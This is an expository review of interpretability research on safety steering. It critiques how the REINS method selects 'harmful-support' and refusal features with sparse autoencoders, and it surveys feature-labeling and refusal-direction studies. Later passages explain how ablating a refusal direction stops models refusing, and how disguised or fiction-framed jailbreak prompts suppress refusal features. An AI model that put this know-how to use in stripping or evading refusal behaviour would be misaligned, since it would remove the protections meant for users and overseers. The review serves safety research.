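Feature B is the most active on refusals, but it is almost as active on neutral answers, so it may respond to polite explanatory prose. C is nearly inactive on neutral answers and quite active on harmful ones, so it may respond to crime as a subject. The method subtracts the larger of the two comparison means, which leaves C with a margin of only 0.4, whereas subtracting their average would leave 1.65. The method treats D's negative margin as zero.

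The final score multiplies the margin by a depth weight, 0.35 + 0.90ρ, and by the context factor from the earlier table. At middle depth the depth weight is 0.8. If A has refusal contexts and E has no particular label, A scores 3.5 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 3.5 and E scores 4.0 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 3.2. A ranks first although E distinguishes refusals better. So when the selected features have refusal contexts, that is partly because the score favors such features.

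The resulting lists are short. For the 4B model, the researchers started with up to eight candidates and kept two, because adding more did not improve the balance between refusals and collapsed text on the calibration prompts. For the 2B model, they kept eight.

The 16 pairs contain only four different refusals, which the researchers supplied because the base model answers nine in ten harmful requests and writes few refusals of its own. A feature could get a large margin by responding to a phrase that the four refusals share. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in features that researchers had credited with reasoning. They selected the features that differed most between reasoning text and other text, then took a few of the words that activate each feature most strongly and inserted them into text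 without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, this activated 45% to 90% of the features.

Ma and colleagues also give a reason to expect SAEs to favor such cues. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue word, which adds 3 to the model's state along one direction. The reasoning itself adds a vector of the same length, but it varies so much from text to text that it is spread over 100 directions at 0.3 each. A sparsity penalty that shrinks every activation by 0.5, and sets those below 0.5 to zero, leaves the cue at 2.5 and removes the other 100. They prove a general version of this result for such penalties and a similar one for TopK. The same could happen with refusals, since the reasons for declining vary more than words like "cannot" do. Comparing refusals with harmful answers would not separate the reasons from the wording, because harmful answers rarely contain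 either.

### Why the two scores are different kinds of evidence

Attribution estimates how changing the feature would affect the target, whereas the refusal margin only describes when the feature is active. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, statistics like the refusal margin cannot determine the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect. In ordinary text, a feature's activation changes together with many other parts of the model's state, but an intervention changes it alone and produces states that ordinary text does not. Two models could behave identically on all observed text and still respond in opposite ways to the same intervention.

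In their experiments, predictions from a linear fit to activations had the right sign in only 17–35% of ablations. That is worse than guessing, perhaps because the fit uses only the last token and predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there. In one example, which they picked after seeing the results, ablating the feature that an activation-based method had ranked first for the "Turkish" prompt hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

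There is therefore a better case that the harmful-support score measures effects, which it must do to fit its name. It is still uncertain whether support for the target words is the same as support for harmful assistance.

### The audit

To find out what kinds of features REINS selects, Ding and colleagues pooled its harmful-support selections over two runs of 300 prompts for the 4B model and three for the 2B model. The runs probably used the same 300 evaluation prompts with different random seeds. REINS selected 12 features per prompt for the 4B model and eight for the 2B model, so each pool contained 7,200 selections. From each pool, they took the 25 most often selected features for which they had evidence about activating contexts, and counted how many had harmful, manipulative or private-data contexts.

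| | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Qwen3.5-2B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All selections | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Selections of the 25 audited features | 2,727 | 1,159 |
| Audited features with harmful contexts | 23 | at least 19 |
| Selections of those features | 2,596 | 1,123 |
| Their share of the audited selections | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Their share of all selections | 36.1% | 15.6% |

Ding and colleagues report the shares of audited selections as "over 95%" and "over 96%", but these figures describe only the 25 most frequent features. In the 4B model, the audited features account for 38% of all selections, or an average of 4.5 of the 12 features that REINS sets to zero on each prompt. In the 2B model, they account for 16%, or an average of 1.3 of the 8 features set to zero.

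Features outside the top 25 may look quite different. In the 2B model, the six audited features outside the harmful group were selected 36 times in total, so at least one of them was selected six times or fewer. A feature outside the top 25 was therefore selected at most six times, unless it lacked context evidence. The remaining 6,041 selections are either spread over at least 1,000 rarely selected features or include many from features whose contexts nobody examined. In the 4B model, the same arithmetic gives at least 69 further features, so the top 25 are more representative there.

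In the REINS audit, which Ding and colleagues call "high-frequency", frequency means how often a feature was among the 12 or eight selected for a prompt. In the SAE literature, the term usually refers to how often a feature fires. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025), for example, uses it for features that are active more than 10% of the time. A feature active on 90% of tokens might never be selected because its attribution is close to zero, while one active on a single token in each prompt might be selected every time. The audit therefore does not show how common the harmful-context features are in ordinary text.

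The contexts include drug use, phishing, theft, intimidation, self-harm, counterfeit money, dark web access and searches for private addresses. Ding and colleagues argue from this variety that REINS selects features that support unsafe assistance across many tasks and do not merely follow the benchmark's topics. But GUISE has prompts on most of these subjects, so the pooled list would look just as varied if REINS had simply selected phishing features for phishing prompts and drug features for drug prompts.

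The selection counts are better evidence on this point. GUISE divides its prompts evenly into five families, such as crime and violence, and then into 15 subcategories and 45 scenarios, so a family makes up 20% of the prompts, a subcategory about 7% and a scenario about 2%. In the 4B model, audited features were selected on 18% of prompts on average. If the evaluation prompts are spread as evenly as the full set, many of these features must be selected well beyond a single scenario or subcategory, though they could still be matching a topic as broad as crime. In the 2B model the average is 5%, which a feature for a single subcategory could reach.

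It is also unclear how surprising the high share of harmful contexts is. All of the prompts in the audit were harmful, so features that are active on them will often have harmful contexts whatever they do in the model. The safety data in the SAEs' training text may also have produced more features for harmful content than a general corpus would. A useful baseline would be the share of harmful contexts among all features that are active on the same prompts. A result of 23 out of 25 would be much less striking if that baseline were 80% than if it were 30%.

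Other researchers would also need the texts behind the labels. According to its page, the *REINS-SAE* release does not include these texts, and its measures of SAE quality do not establish what any individual feature means. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence for what a feature responds to. For moderate evidence, the label must predict the feature's activity on new texts, including texts where the feature should stay inactive.

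### Results that follow from the scoring rules

Ding and colleagues also report that the two lists hardly overlap. None of the 7,200 harmful-support selections in the 4B model was one of its refusal features. In the 2B model, three selections (0.04%) were. They conclude that the two roles are functionally separate.

Most of this separation would appear even if the roles were not separate in the model. The context factors lower refusal-context features on the harmful-support list and harmful-context features on the refusal list. The refusal margin also penalizes any feature that is active on harmful answers, so features that score well on the refusal list tend to be inactive, or only weakly active, in the answers that supply the harmful-support targets. A feature with zero activation always has zero attribution. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) describes "double dipping", the statistical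 mistake of using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. Something similar happens here, because the context labels help separate the lists and that separation then counts as a finding.

The refusal lists are also so short that overlap would be rare by chance, so the low percentage by itself is very little evidence of whether the model keeps the two roles apart. In the 4B model, REINS can select from 368,640 features in the permitted layers, and only two of them are on the refusal list. With 7,200 random selections, the expected number of matches would be 0.04. For the 2B model, which has eight refusal features, it would be at most 0.35. The three observed matches are several times more than random selection would give, but three is too few to support a strong conclusion, and they could even be one prompt counted once in each of the three runs.

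A stronger test would drop the context factors, select features by attribution alone, and count how many refusal-context features appear. If almost none still appeared, the separation would come from the model rather than from the selection method. The researchers could also check how often the refusal features are active on harmful prompts, since a feature that is never active there cannot be selected.

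The most informative result of the audit is that harmful contexts are much more common than unlabelled ones, which the scoring rules do not explain. The cap gives both kinds of feature a factor of 1.0, and the 4B model has no penalty for text-mechanics features. Of that model's 25 most frequent features, 23 have harmful contexts. Few refusal-context or formatting features could have taken those places, but features about film, business, science or ordinary instructions could have. These features were also active, because GUISE presents its harmful requests as film scripts, business plans and scientific reports.

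Ding and colleagues note that REINS selects features mainly from the middle and late layers, and suggest that it therefore acts on the answer more than on the model's reading of the prompt. However, the method excludes earlier layers, so all selections must come from these. Even within the permitted range, the last two layers of the 4B model supply 36.5% of its selections, compared with 11% if selections were spread evenly and roughly 14% if they followed the depth weights.

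Little computation separates features in the last layers from the next word, so they naturally have large attributions to particular words. Their activating contexts may be a poor guide to what they do. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. They then measured how many of the tokens that activate the feature are on this list, and how much raising the feature increases the probability of the listed tokens. Few features scored highly on both measures. In the last third of the layers, the tokens that activated a feature barely overlapped with those it promoted.

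One feature from an early layer was active on the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues strongly increased its activation, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A label based on the text that activates the feature would not have described this effect. If features in Qwen's late layers behave similarly, a late feature's activity on text about theft is weak evidence that it helps the model assist with theft.

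### The money-laundering case

In one GUISE prompt that Ding and colleagues describe, the user claims to run a crowdfunding campaign for an independent film and asks how to make a backer's illicit money look like many small donations. Some of the harmful-support features that REINS selects for this prompt have contexts about obtaining drugs and looking up private addresses.

The prompt mentions neither drugs nor addresses, so Ding and colleagues conclude that these features are more than keyword detectors and call them "transferable directions for harmful support". On this reading, the model has learned a general way of giving practical help with wrongdoing and uses the same features for laundering as for drug deals. Setting these features to zero would then weaken harmful assistance even on subjects that have no dedicated SAE feature.

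The features could also represent illicit subject matter. Texts about buying drugs, tracing people and laundering money all tend to mention secrecy, payment and avoiding detection. The prompt does too, with phrases such as "gray-market cash". A feature for this shared subject would be active on the prompt whether the model went on to help or to refuse. It would presumably also be active on a newspaper report about a laundering trial.

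The way REINS builds its target makes this second reading more plausible, because its filter often removes the words most likely to distinguish helping from refusing. Without intervention, the model's answer begins "To execute this strategy effectively", which shows it going along with the request, but "execute", "strategy" and "effectively" do not occur in the prompt. REINS drops all three from the target if any other less common word in the opening does occur in the prompt. It would then measure support for words like "campaign" or "cash", which could just as well appear in a refusal ("I can't help you disguise cash as campaign donations"). A harm-recognition feature could raise the probability of such words and get a positive attribution, even if its main effect were to make the model refuse.

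The first reading could still be right. In a model that answers nine in ten of these prompts harmfully, the features that represent the subject and those that contribute to the harmful answer may largely be the same. A general feature for assistance with wrongdoing would also raise the probability of the topic words, because the harmful answer contains them. The attribution score would be high for either kind of feature, so we cannot use it to tell which kind REINS has found.

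A model can represent harmful content internally and still refuse a request. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, translated the intermediate states of small Qwen1.5 models into words. One model refused two harmful requests, yet "credentials" and "phishing" were among the 20 strongest words in its intermediate states. The researchers had a language model assign each word a role, with separate categories for harmful goals, the means of achieving them, hazard recognition and safety control. This language model was given only the request, its type of hazard and the word, so the model and layer the word came from could not influence its choice. The REINS audit puts harmful, manipulative and private-data contexts into a single group. Coding them in the same blinded way would show how many describe a method and how many describe or warn about a danger.

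When REINS is active, the answer to the laundering prompt begins "I cannot assist with". But REINS sets 12 features to zero and raises two refusal features at the same time, so the change doesn't show what the drug or address features contributed. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly note that REINS combines several interventions, so it could outperform simpler steering methods without its features having more accurate meanings. Ding and colleagues call their analysis "an operational account based on selected SAE feature sets" and say that it does not describe complete circuits.

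A simple test could use the harmless prompt that GUISE already pairs with the laundering prompt. It asks how independent filmmakers legitimately build support for a crowdfunding campaign. If REINS also selected the drug and address features for this question, those features would have little to do with harm of any kind. If it didn't, a second test could use a journalist's request to explain how a court proved that a film's donations were laundered money. This request involves the illicit subject but doesn't ask for harmful help. Features for the subject should still receive high attributions, while features that specifically support harmful help should not.

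## Naming a feature from the text that activates it

In the money-laundering case, a description such as "obtaining drugs" summarizes the text that activates a feature. Researchers name most SAE features this way, because training produces features with numbers but no names. A single layer can have tens of thousands of features, so a language model usually reads the text and writes the labels.

### How researchers write a label

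Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record where the feature is active. They give some of these passages, usually including those that activate the feature most strongly, to a language model called the explainer, which writes a short description of the feature. A second language model, the scorer, uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new passages. The description's score depends on how often these predictions are right.

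The explainer's label is based on a small sample of the feature's activity. *Group-SAE* (2024) gave the explainer 20 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, ten that activated the feature and ten random ones, from a collection of 10 million tokens. A feature active on 0.6% of tokens, the average in the Qwen SAEs, would be active on about 60,000 tokens in that collection. If the sample includes only the strongest examples, the label may fit those and little else. For instance, Ronge and colleagues found a Llama 3.1 feature with a label about climate change that was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

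### Detection scoring and generation scoring

Detection scoring tests whether a scorer can use a feature's label to pick out the passages that activate it. Suppose a researcher gives the scorer the label "phishing" and 20 new passages, ten of which activate the feature, but withholds the activations. The scorer predicts whether each passage activates the feature. If it says yes to nine of the active passages and one of the inactive ones, it is right 18 times out of 20, and the label scores 0.9. Guessing would score about 0.5.

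In a variant called fuzzing, which works on tokens, the scorer sees passages with some words highlighted and judges whether those words activate the feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found a correlation of about 0.73 between fuzzing and detection scores, but the two can differ widely. The label of one Gemma 2 feature scored 0.9 on fuzzing and only 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognized the right words once they were highlighted, but did not expect the same passages to activate the feature. As a baseline, labels for an SAE with random, untrained weights scored about 0.55 on both tests.

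Detection scores also depend on which passages the researcher chooses. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of passages will probably contain neither, so a scorer that answers no every time would give the incorrect label "Socrates" a perfect score. With ten active passages, half of them about Los Angeles, and ten inactive ones, the same label would score only 0.75.

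Balancing the sample does not make the inactive passages harder to tell from the active ones. If the active passages are all instructions for phishing and the inactive ones are about football and gardening, then "phishing", "crime" and "instructions for phishing" all get perfect scores. A high detection score is therefore no reason to prefer one of these labels to the others.

Generation scoring works in the opposite direction. A language model receives only the label and writes new texts that should activate the feature. The researcher runs these texts through the model and the SAE and records the feature's highest activation in each. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not. A label passes if the first group has the higher mean. This test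 is lenient. If only one of the first five texts activates the feature, at 10, the group's mean is 2, and the label passes as long as the other group's mean is below 2.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports both this score and how often texts generated to fit a label activate the feature. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, scored 63% on the first, more lenient test and 21% on the second. Labels written by GPT-5 scored 77% and 39%, so even with the stronger explainer, most of the generated texts apparently did not activate the feature.

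In one of their examples, a Neuronpedia label described coding syntax related to web development. A generated sentence about an HTML template fit the label well, but the feature's activation was zero because it responds to the programming language Dart. In another, GPT-5 had labeled a feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s". The sentence "The analyst checks the figures twice" also gave zero activation, because the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

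He, Zhao and colleagues trained their own explainer, using the activations of texts generated from its labels as the reward. It did better, but across the features tested in the same Gemma layer, these texts still triggered the feature only 46% of the time on average. Its label for the Dart feature led to a text with an activation of 135.5, well above the recorded maximum of 80.6. But this reward favors labels that contain the feature's trigger words, so a label like the Dart one, which names specific files and classes, can score well even if it is too narrow.

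Detection and generation scoring therefore catch different mistakes. The broad label "web development" fails on generation but could do well on detection, since Dart code looks like programming and most random passages don't. The narrow label "Socrates" does well on generation, because every text about Socrates activates the feature, but it fails on detection if the sample includes passages that mention Los Angeles. A label for a safety feature should pass both tests.

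### Features that miss text they should match

When a text generated from a feature's label does not activate the feature, either the label is wrong or the feature is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two by leaving out the label. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked for ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it.

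One test covered 2,061 features from a Gemma 2 SAE with about a million features. Most did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts that failed to activate a feature were similar to the original passages, people compared them without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of other passages that did activate the feature.

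These figures probably understate the problem. The researchers excluded 79% of the features they had sampled, either because the features were too rare to provide 15 examples or because they often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider.

Tian and colleagues give the example of a "harmful requests" feature. Studying it may show how the model handles harmful requests in general if the feature is active on all of them, but if it is active on only some, the result applies only to those. In early trials, they noticed that adding an automatic label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They suspect that these labels are sometimes too general, which fits the Dart case.

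### Labels that do not tell features apart

Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 whose labels mention coffee, including the one that also responds to "coffin". Five of them are in the same layer, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each of the five, the researchers chose ten words that fitted its label better than the other four labels. Only two of the five lists activated their own feature most strongly. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and affected the model's output differently.

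A feature labeled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Another, labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was also active on a sentence about a photographer setting the exposure for a sunset, so it seems to respond to the word "exposure". Someone searching the labels for hazards could easily have counted this feature as safety-relevant.

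Ronge and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations and also found features whose labels worked well, so we can't estimate an error rate from the cases. Zhang and Wang came closer to measuring one. They sampled over 28,000 features from more than 600 SAEs. For each feature, they gave a language model the label and three passages, one each with low, medium and high activation, and had it rank the passages by activation. Random guessing would produce the correct order one time in six.

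The ranking test can distinguish labels that yes-or-no scoring cannot. For example, a feature that is strongly active on refusals and moderately active on crime reports would get the same yes-or-no answers as one with the strengths reversed. In 80 artificial cases where only the high and middle strengths were swapped, the ranking test scored the correct description higher in all 80, while yes-or-no methods did so in at most 22.

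Zhang and Wang then grouped features by dominance, which is each feature's average share of the total activation. The language model ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. They call this hidden polysemanticity, because an SAE can appear to have single-meaning features on average while its most dominant features mix several meanings. The gap is small, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it. It was larger for BatchTopK SAEs, the type that Ding and colleagues trained, where the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant 69.9%. For most purposes, overall accuracy matters more than the gap. Labels did far better than guessing but still failed on more than a third of the questions.

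### Contrastive labels for 75 features

Showing the explainer how a feature differs from its neighbors can make labels more specific. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From an SAE with 12,288 features, they kept the 75 whose mean activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. For each feature, they gave GPT-5.4-mini the eight prompts that activated the feature most, the eight that activated it least, and six that activated it much more than they activated similar features. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a label of three to six words and noted what activates the feature, what doesn't, and which examples don't fit.

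Some features respond to quite specific kinds of request. One responds to requests to bully or humiliate someone, and the 50 prompts that activated it most strongly were all harmful. Another responds to requests to write a sentence using given words, and its top 50 prompts were all harmless.

No single description fit some other features, and the researchers marked their labels "(weak)". One feature is active on requests for conspiracy stories, such as a faked moon landing, and on requests to extract the subject line from a company email. An explainer given only harmful prompts would have labeled it "conspiracy theories" with no sign of a problem. Two people rated 25 of the 75 labels, and their average rating was 0.76, on a scale where 0.66 means that the label covers the clear plurality of the feature's top 50 prompts and 1 means more than 90% of them.

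Many of the features that mattered most for predicting refusal were hard to name. Habibi and colleagues used the 75 features to predict how likely the model was to refuse. Of the ten features with the largest weights on one set of harmful prompts, six have labels that describe them as weak, polysemantic or without a coherent theme.

### Topic, speech and causal role

Even accurate labels can describe different kinds of things. "Drugs" describes a topic, while "declining a request" and "giving instructions" describe kinds of speech. "Harmful support" describes a causal role, since it implies that the feature makes a harmful answer more likely.

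Activating contexts are good evidence about a feature's topic and speech, which a reader can see in the text, but not about its causal role. The passages usually come from existing text, so the feature had no part in producing the words that follow each activation. A feature that is active just before instructions for a crime may anticipate them, but the text does not show whether it would make the model more likely to write them.

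Templeton and colleagues give an example of how much a feature's topic can differ from its role. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on texts describing drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Classifying it by its contexts, as in the REINS audit, would have put it in the harmful group. But when Claude answered a request for instructions to make an illegal drug with "I cannot", this feature had the highest attribution of all features for the word "cannot". It seems to have supported the refusal on this prompt.

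That is an attribution estimate for one word of one answer, and the feature may do other things elsewhere. By contrast, Habibi and colleagues found a feature that activates on requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups and was associated with less refusal. The Llama model refused 32% of the 50 prompts that activated it most, compared with a baseline of 42.9%. They attribute this to the model's failure to refuse such requests reliably. This is only a correlation, but it shows why no general rule connects harmful contexts with either refusing or helping.

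A label based on the text that activates a feature can still be a reasonable first guess about the feature's effect. Templeton and colleagues increased the activation of several features they had named this way, and the model's behavior changed as the names suggested. They also reported seeing no evidence of features whose effects differed from what their contexts implied. The feature behind "cannot" is an exception only if the label "harm" is taken to mean that the feature causes harm, rather than that it detects harm.

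The researchers warn against inferring too much from safety-relevant features. They expect such features in any model whose training text includes stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so the features' existence alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. For example, when a person asked Claude about itself, one of the active features represented AI that escapes human control, but the researchers point out that the model may use such a feature to explain that its training is meant to make it harmless. They think it is more informative to study when a feature is active, and which features must be active or inactive before Claude will give advice on making weapons.

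### Control texts for a "harmful support" label

Better-chosen texts can at least settle the questions of topic and speech. Suppose the contexts that activate a feature most strongly are all answers explaining how to run a phishing scam. The table lists five things the feature might respond to and, for each, where the feature would be active.

| Control text | Phishing | Crime in general | Instructions | Harmful instructions | Replies to harmful requests |
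|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer explaining how to phish | Active | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| News report on a phishing trial | Active | Active | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Refusal that mentions phishing | Active | Active | Silent | Silent | Active |
| Answer explaining how to repot a plant | Silent | Silent | Active | Silent | Silent |
| Answer explaining how to counterfeit money | Silent | Active | Active | Active | Active |

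Each column has a different pattern, so four controls can in principle distinguish the five descriptions. In practice, a researcher needs several texts of each kind. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 would fail to activate on three texts in a row that fit its description one time in eight, but on ten in a row less than one time in a thousand.

The texts should also share a format and, where possible, a length. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot with Gemma 3 that looked for features that differ between test-like and ordinary prompts. Most of the features with large differences responded to formatting. The "exposure" feature suggests one more control, a text that uses a key word in an unrelated sense. For phishing, this could be an article on how computer security got its vocabulary.

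Templeton and colleagues used this approach on a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which ruled out typing errors in general. It was active on a division by zero, which involves no misspelling. They concluded that the feature responds to many kinds of errors in code. They noted that these tests showed only what the feature responds to, and ran separate interventions to find out what it does.

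Likewise, even if the phishing feature fits the fourth column perfectly, the model may be using it either to continue harmful instructions or to detect them and stop.

### Describing a feature by the words it promotes

Labels can also come from a feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the model's state. Gur-Arieh and colleagues test two ways of reading it. The first multiplies the direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every possible next token. It then lists the 50 tokens with the highest scores, which the feature promotes most directly, and the 50 with the lowest, which it suppresses. The second method increases the feature's activation while the model reads 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, an explainer turns the list of tokens into a label.

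The text that activates a feature can be quite different from the words the feature promotes. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives a simple example of a unit that responds to the word "on" and promotes "behalf". Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, because it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the promoted words might have labeled it a violence feature.

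Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe a feature's effect on output. They had the model write texts with the feature raised, then with each of two random features raised. They then gave a language model the label and asked it to pick the matching set, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAE features in Gemma 2's residual stream, labels from activating text succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 57% for labels from the first output method and 55% for those from the second. The order was reversed on the test of which inputs activate the feature. Across models, the gaps reached 15 to 30 percentage points in both directions. Combining activating text with promoted tokens worked best overall, adding 6 to 10 points on both tests for Gemma 2.

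So a label based only on activating text was right about the feature's effect roughly half the time, in a test where the floor was a third. Such labels may be least reliable about effects in late layers, from which REINS takes many of its harmful-support features. He, Zhao and colleagues tested labels at five depths of Gemma 2 9B and found the lowest output score at the deepest, although the labels still predicted the activating text well there. This agrees with Arad and colleagues' finding that the tokens that activate a late feature are rarely the ones it promotes.

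Output-side labels have their own weaknesses. *Circuit Insights* notes that lists of promoted tokens often include unrelated or random terms, so an explainer has to guess which ones matter. Output-side labels also suit refusal better than harmful support. A feature that promotes "cannot" and "sorry" is clearly connected to refusal, but a harmful answer may open with "To" or "First", as a recipe would, so a list headed by those words would not show that a feature supports harmful answers.

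The first method also captures only a feature's direct effect on the next token. A harm-recognition feature in a middle layer might cause a refusal by activating other features in later layers, without directly promoting refusal words. The contexts that activate it would then be about crime, and the tokens it promotes might be too, so neither list would show that the feature causes a refusal.

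## Recognising harm and refusing as separate internal steps

If a harm-recognition feature causes refusals by activating other features, then refusing takes at least two steps. The best-known early finding about refusal suggested a simpler mechanism. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that one direction in each model's residual stream largely governed refusal. The models rarely refused harmful requests when the researchers removed the part of the state along this direction, and they refused even harmless requests when the researchers added the direction.

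The refusal direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Like other contrasts between harmful and harmless prompts, it mixes recognising harm with deciding to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does, and that the direction might represent harm or danger.

Later work both supports and limits the finding. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing such a direction lowered a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20% and left its rate on benign requests at zero. But *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that refusal in Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters involves several directions rather than one.

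A single direction can also consist of several features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses an SAE to break down the refusal direction of a small model. Several refusal-style features contribute to the direction, but only one accounts for its causal effect. That feature promotes the word "as" in English and Chinese, presumably because refusals often begin "As an AI". In that model, the direction may affect refusal largely by controlling the first word of the response.

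### Features shared across kinds of harm

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether harm and refusal have separate features. They studied the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs that other researchers had trained on the base versions. They selected features whose decoder directions lie close to the refusal direction and ranked them by attribution to the first word of a refusal. They made a separate list for each of seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm, and excluded four other categories because the models did not reliably refuse them.

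Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all seven lists. Yeo and colleagues suspected that these shared features belong to refusal itself and that the rest represent particular kinds of harm. They tested this by changing one group of features while holding the other at its original values. In every category, turning down the shared features produced far more harmful answers than turning down features specific to other categories. It also produced more than turning down the features specific to the category being tested, which they had not expected. In Llama, turning down the category-specific features alone had little effect.

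Yeo and colleagues therefore call the shared features refusal features and the category-specific ones harm features. They established each group's effect before checking whether the features' automatic labels were plausible, rather than sorting the features by label, because a label can fail to describe a feature's effect. Several labels were plausible, with descriptions related to caution or to needing approval. But one Llama refusal feature is labelled "references to advertising and promotional content", and a researcher searching the labels for refusal or caution would have missed it.

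However, this sorting cannot distinguish refusal features from features that recognise harm in general. A feature that responds to any harmful request would appear on all seven lists, and turning it down would reduce refusal in every category, so it would count as a refusal feature. Yeo and colleagues also found features for violence, legal terminology and consequences that appear in several categories but not all. They suggest that there may be more than two steps, from harm through legality and consequences to refusal.

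Their method also could not have found most harmful-support features, because it starts from features whose decoder directions resemble the refusal direction. There is no reason to expect a feature that promotes harmful answers to be among them.

### From harm features to refusal features

If the harm features trigger the refusal features, turning down the harm features should make the refusal features less active. Yeo and colleagues measured this on the tokens that close the prompt, where the refusal features are most active. Their measure is

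suppression = (activity before − activity after) / activity before

so a fall from 10 to 5.2 is a suppression of 48%. The table gives their results, along with those of a later comparison between disguised harmful requests and plain versions of the same requests.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of refusal-feature activity after turning down:** | | |
| Harm features | 48% | 51% |
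| Random features | 5% | 19% |
| **Loss of refusal-feature activity under disguise:** | | |
| Model answers the disguised request | 73% | 40% |
| Model still refuses | 18% | 10% |
| **Loss of harm-feature activity under disguise:** | | |
| Model answers the disguised request | 49% | 10% |
| Model still refuses | 30% | 5% |

Turning down the harm features cut the refusal features' activity by about half in both models. The probability that the answer would begin with "I", as in "I cannot", fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Turning down random features lowered it by 0.06 and 0.04, respectively. This is direct evidence that the harm features help cause refusal.

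The random sets were 100 times larger than the sets of harm features, which makes the control look stricter than it probably was. The intervention multiplies each activation by a constant, so a feature at zero stays at zero. On average, 0.6% of features in the Qwen SAEs are active on a token, so a set of 1,000 random features would contain about six active ones. A better control would use features that are as active on the prompt as the harm features. The intervention also pushed activations past zero, so ordinary ablation would probably have had a smaller effect.

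To compare disguised requests with plain ones, Yeo and colleagues used prompts from WildJailbreak that conceal a harmful aim behind innocent wording. Both models answered about 70% of them. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts so that the harm was obvious. In one pair, both prompts ask for an article recommending honey for babies under a year old, which is dangerous. The disguised version sets the request in an imaginary world, and the refusal features were 45% less active on it than on the plain version.

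In Llama, successful disguises lowered refusal-feature activity by 40% but harm-feature activity by only 10%. The model seems to have still detected most of the harm, but this activated its refusal features less. In Gemma, both kinds of feature became much less active. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the disguises replaced the harmful verbs that activate Gemma's harm features. These results are correlations, and refusal features were less active when the models did not refuse partly because the researchers chose those features for their effect on refusal.

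A different kind of jailbreak gives clearer evidence that the two steps can be separated. Yeo and colleagues appended phrases that present a request as fiction or satire, without changing the request itself. These models process text from left to right, so the added phrases could not change the harm features on the request's own tokens. The refusal features still lost 72% of their activity in Gemma and 35% in Llama.

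### Recognizing harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion without using SAEs. In a chat model's prompt, a few template tokens follow the user's instruction and mark where the answer should begin. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's state at the last token of the instruction with its state at the last token of the whole prompt.

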